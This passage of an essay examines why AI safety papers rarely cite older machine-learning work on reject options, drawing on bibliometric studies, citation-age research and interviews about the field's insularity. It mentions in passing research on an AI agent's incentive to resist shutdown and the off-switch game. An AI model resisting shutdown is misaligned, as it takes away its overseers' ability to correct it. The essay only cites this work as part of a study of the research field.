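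Jaeger and colleagues cite NeurIPS papers from all four groups, so the groups lost touch even though they published at the same conference, one of the largest in machine learning. Using separate tests seems to have been enough to cause this, because a researcher who never has to beat a rival's method has little reason to read about it. The gap between safety and pattern recognition is therefore less surprising, since safety papers on corrigibility shared no test with work on reading machines.

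Combining the approaches has since improved on the simple method. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) combined the highest probability with a measure of how far an image lies from training examples of the predicted class. This matched or improved on the highest probability alone in 382 of 385 tests with altered or unusual images. Some gains were tiny, and the largest were for weaker networks and for natural photographs that differed from the training data. In the older terms, Shin and Kim added a form of distance rejection to Chow's rule.

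### What studies of the AI safety community measured

Several recent studies describe AI safety as isolated, mostly from AI ethics, which studies present harms such as discrimination. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped which researchers had written papers together.

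Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one community. Chains of up to five collaborations connected 16.9 percent of the pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with the 21.5 percent expected if authors had been labelled at random. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest chains between the communities. Most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network, since the figure was still 52.9 percent after the labels were shuffled. The communities also overlap more than the 83.1 percent figure suggests, as just over half of the 4,564 authors in the network had published work that matched both safety and ethics keywords.

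Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship rather than citations because citations are a noisy sign of influence. Their map therefore can't show whether safety researchers read or cite people they don't work with. It leaves out preprints and papers published before 2020. A paper on reject options that contained none of their 216 keywords would also have been left out.

The result also depends on the definition of safety. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 conference papers, and put work on robustness, uncertainty and explanation in narrow or deployed models in a category separate from safety. Reject options would most naturally fall into that separate category. Roytburg and Miller had no such category and described robustness as a safety concern, so their "safety" community may already include some people who study reject options.

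Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the topics of 1,780 safety papers and 1,770 ethics papers, using titles and abstracts. They found shared concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. They warn that when communities work side by side without engaging with each other, one can "rediscover" the other's concepts without citing them. Their comparison shows where this could happen, but not whether it has. They had to collect many of the safety papers from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers because AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, which supports separate venues as an explanation for the missing citations.

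Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, examined four places where the AI safety community forms and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that people interested in both effective altruism, a movement to do as much good as possible, and risks to humanity's survival have merged into one community with its own ways of producing knowledge. A newcomer who learns the field this way would learn about corrigibility early and might never come across Chow's work. But Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe this community, not to explore others in depth.

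None of these four studies counted how often safety papers cite older machine learning research. Measuring the gap between safety and ethics research would not answer that question, because a researcher could ignore ethics and still know pattern recognition well.

### Why safety researchers work outside established fields

Safety researchers have given practical reasons for avoiding academic publishing. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports three reasons that David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, often heard from researchers outside universities. The researchers said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and were too busy with other things.

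Others worry about time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a very long time in AI. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may not want to spend time writing. Academics had also given the field little encouragement. According to Krueger, most considered it "very fringe" until quite recently.

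In a reply to Krueger's post *Publish or perish*, one writer argued that preparing results for a machine-learning conference would cut some people's other useful work by at least half. The writer expected good safety ideas to reach other researchers anyway, through people employed in computer science departments.

That may be right about ideas leaving the safety community, but Chow's work had to reach that community from outside. None of these reasons prevents anyone from reading old papers, which takes much less time than getting a paper through a conference. But researchers who skip the conference do lose a referee who might have recognised the problem. Transformer reports a similar complaint from language researchers, who say that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, "reinvent" existing methods because they don't engage with academic venues. This is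 only a complaint, and Transformer gives no count of the reinventions.

### A preference for recent work

Researchers in a fast-moving field may concentrate on work from the last few years because they assume that anything older is obsolete or already built into newer work. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) examined about 300,000 preprints from 2013 to 2022. In four areas of AI, the average age of a reference fell from more than 12 years to less than 7. In natural language processing, the share of references at least ten years old fell from 14 percent to below 4 percent. Over the same period, the average age of a reference rose from 13.3 to 14.7 years in statistical methodology and from 13.0 to 14.2 years in data structures and algorithms.

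Nguyen and Eger think this reflects the pace of AI research rather than a bias against old papers. When a field produces more knowledge each year, more of what is worth citing is new. In their data, submissions in language processing grew about 32-fold, so even an author who chose references at random would have picked mostly recent ones.

Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, disagree that growth is the whole explanation. They sampled papers from 20 fields and found that references to older work had declined in many of them. The decline from the previous peak was 12.8 percent in language processing and 5.5 percent in machine learning, although the paper is inconsistent about whether these figures measure the average age of references or the share more than ten years old. After they adjusted for the number of papers, the decline in language processing was still 10.4 percent.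 The adjustment is crude, because it divides the average age by the logarithm of the number of papers and doesn't model which papers an author could have cited. The result makes growth a less convincing explanation but doesn't rule it out.

A preference for recent work does not fully explain the missing citations. A 1970 paper was unlikely to appear in an AI reference list by 2016, but such a preference should have affected all AI authors, and those who wrote about rejection kept citing Chow. Mozannar and Sontag cited him in 2020, when machine learning references were on average less than eight years old. Rivest and Sloan did not cite him in 1988, nor did Li and colleagues in 2008, long before the decline that Nguyen and Eger measured. The safety authors also cited other old sources, so they were willing to cite old work they knew about.

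Recency explains KWIK's later disappearance better. The paper was eight years old when the two 2016 agendas cited it, and 16 years old when Plaut and colleagues left it out. Nothing shows that they omitted it because of its age, but the pattern is what one would expect if researchers tend to cite recent work.

### A source too familiar to name

Some ideas become so well known that people stop citing their source, which Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". Few engineers, for example, cite Newton when they calculate a force. If Chow's rule had become equally well known, the missing citations would be a sign of his influence, and AI safety researchers could have used his idea without thinking it needed a reference.

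Authors who take a result for granted usually mention it briefly, under its ordinary name, without presenting it as a discovery. Le Cun and colleagues fit this pattern because they reported their reject rate without defending the practice. The off-switch paper also fits, because it mentions the theorem on the value of information without citing a source.

The safety papers don't treat rejection like this. Taylor and colleagues presented detecting ambiguity as an open research topic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that asking has no downside, and did not mention that decision theorists and engineers had already worked out what to do when it does. If they had regarded Chow's rule as common knowledge, a sentence about it would have been useful to their readers.

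Specialists in rejection also still cite Chow, though they have forgotten some details, such as how much his 1957 paper already contained. The idea may have been too familiar to need a citation in a postal laboratory around 1990, but there is little sign that it was that familiar in AI safety 25 years later.

### A different problem

Researchers should cite work whose ideas they use, and it is helpful to mention other work on the same question. Neither reason applies if the older work answers a different question. Chow's work did not address the central difficulty for Soares and colleagues, which was an agent's incentive to resist shutdown.

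The two fields may also need different kinds of assurance. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that mainstream AI research tries to improve average results, such as mean accuracy, whereas alignment research has to prepare for the worst case. Chow minimised an average loss. His 1957 formula can assign an enormous loss to a catastrophic mistake, but it also requires the probability of that mistake, which nobody can estimate from past cases if the disaster has never happened. This is why Cohen and Hutter turned to pessimism instead.

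If this explained all the omissions, safety authors would cite the older work wherever the problems coincided, but they do so only sometimes. Taylor and colleagues cited KWIK for the kind of guarantee they wanted, but neither Cohen and Hutter nor Plaut and colleagues cited it, though they wanted something similar. The fields also don't divide into one concerned with average cases and one concerned with worst cases. In the older work, Rivest and Sloan required a learner that was never wrong, and Chow described an error-free machine. In AI safety, the off-switch game compares average payoffs, as Chow did.

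This explanation is convincing for Soares and colleagues but covers only part of the off-switch paper, because a robot penalised for each question faces Chow's choice between answering and rejecting. It is weakest for Amodei and colleagues' discussion of how to estimate a model's error rate without labelled answers. Chow's 1970 method would probably not have met their needs, but it addressed the same problem and deserved a mention.
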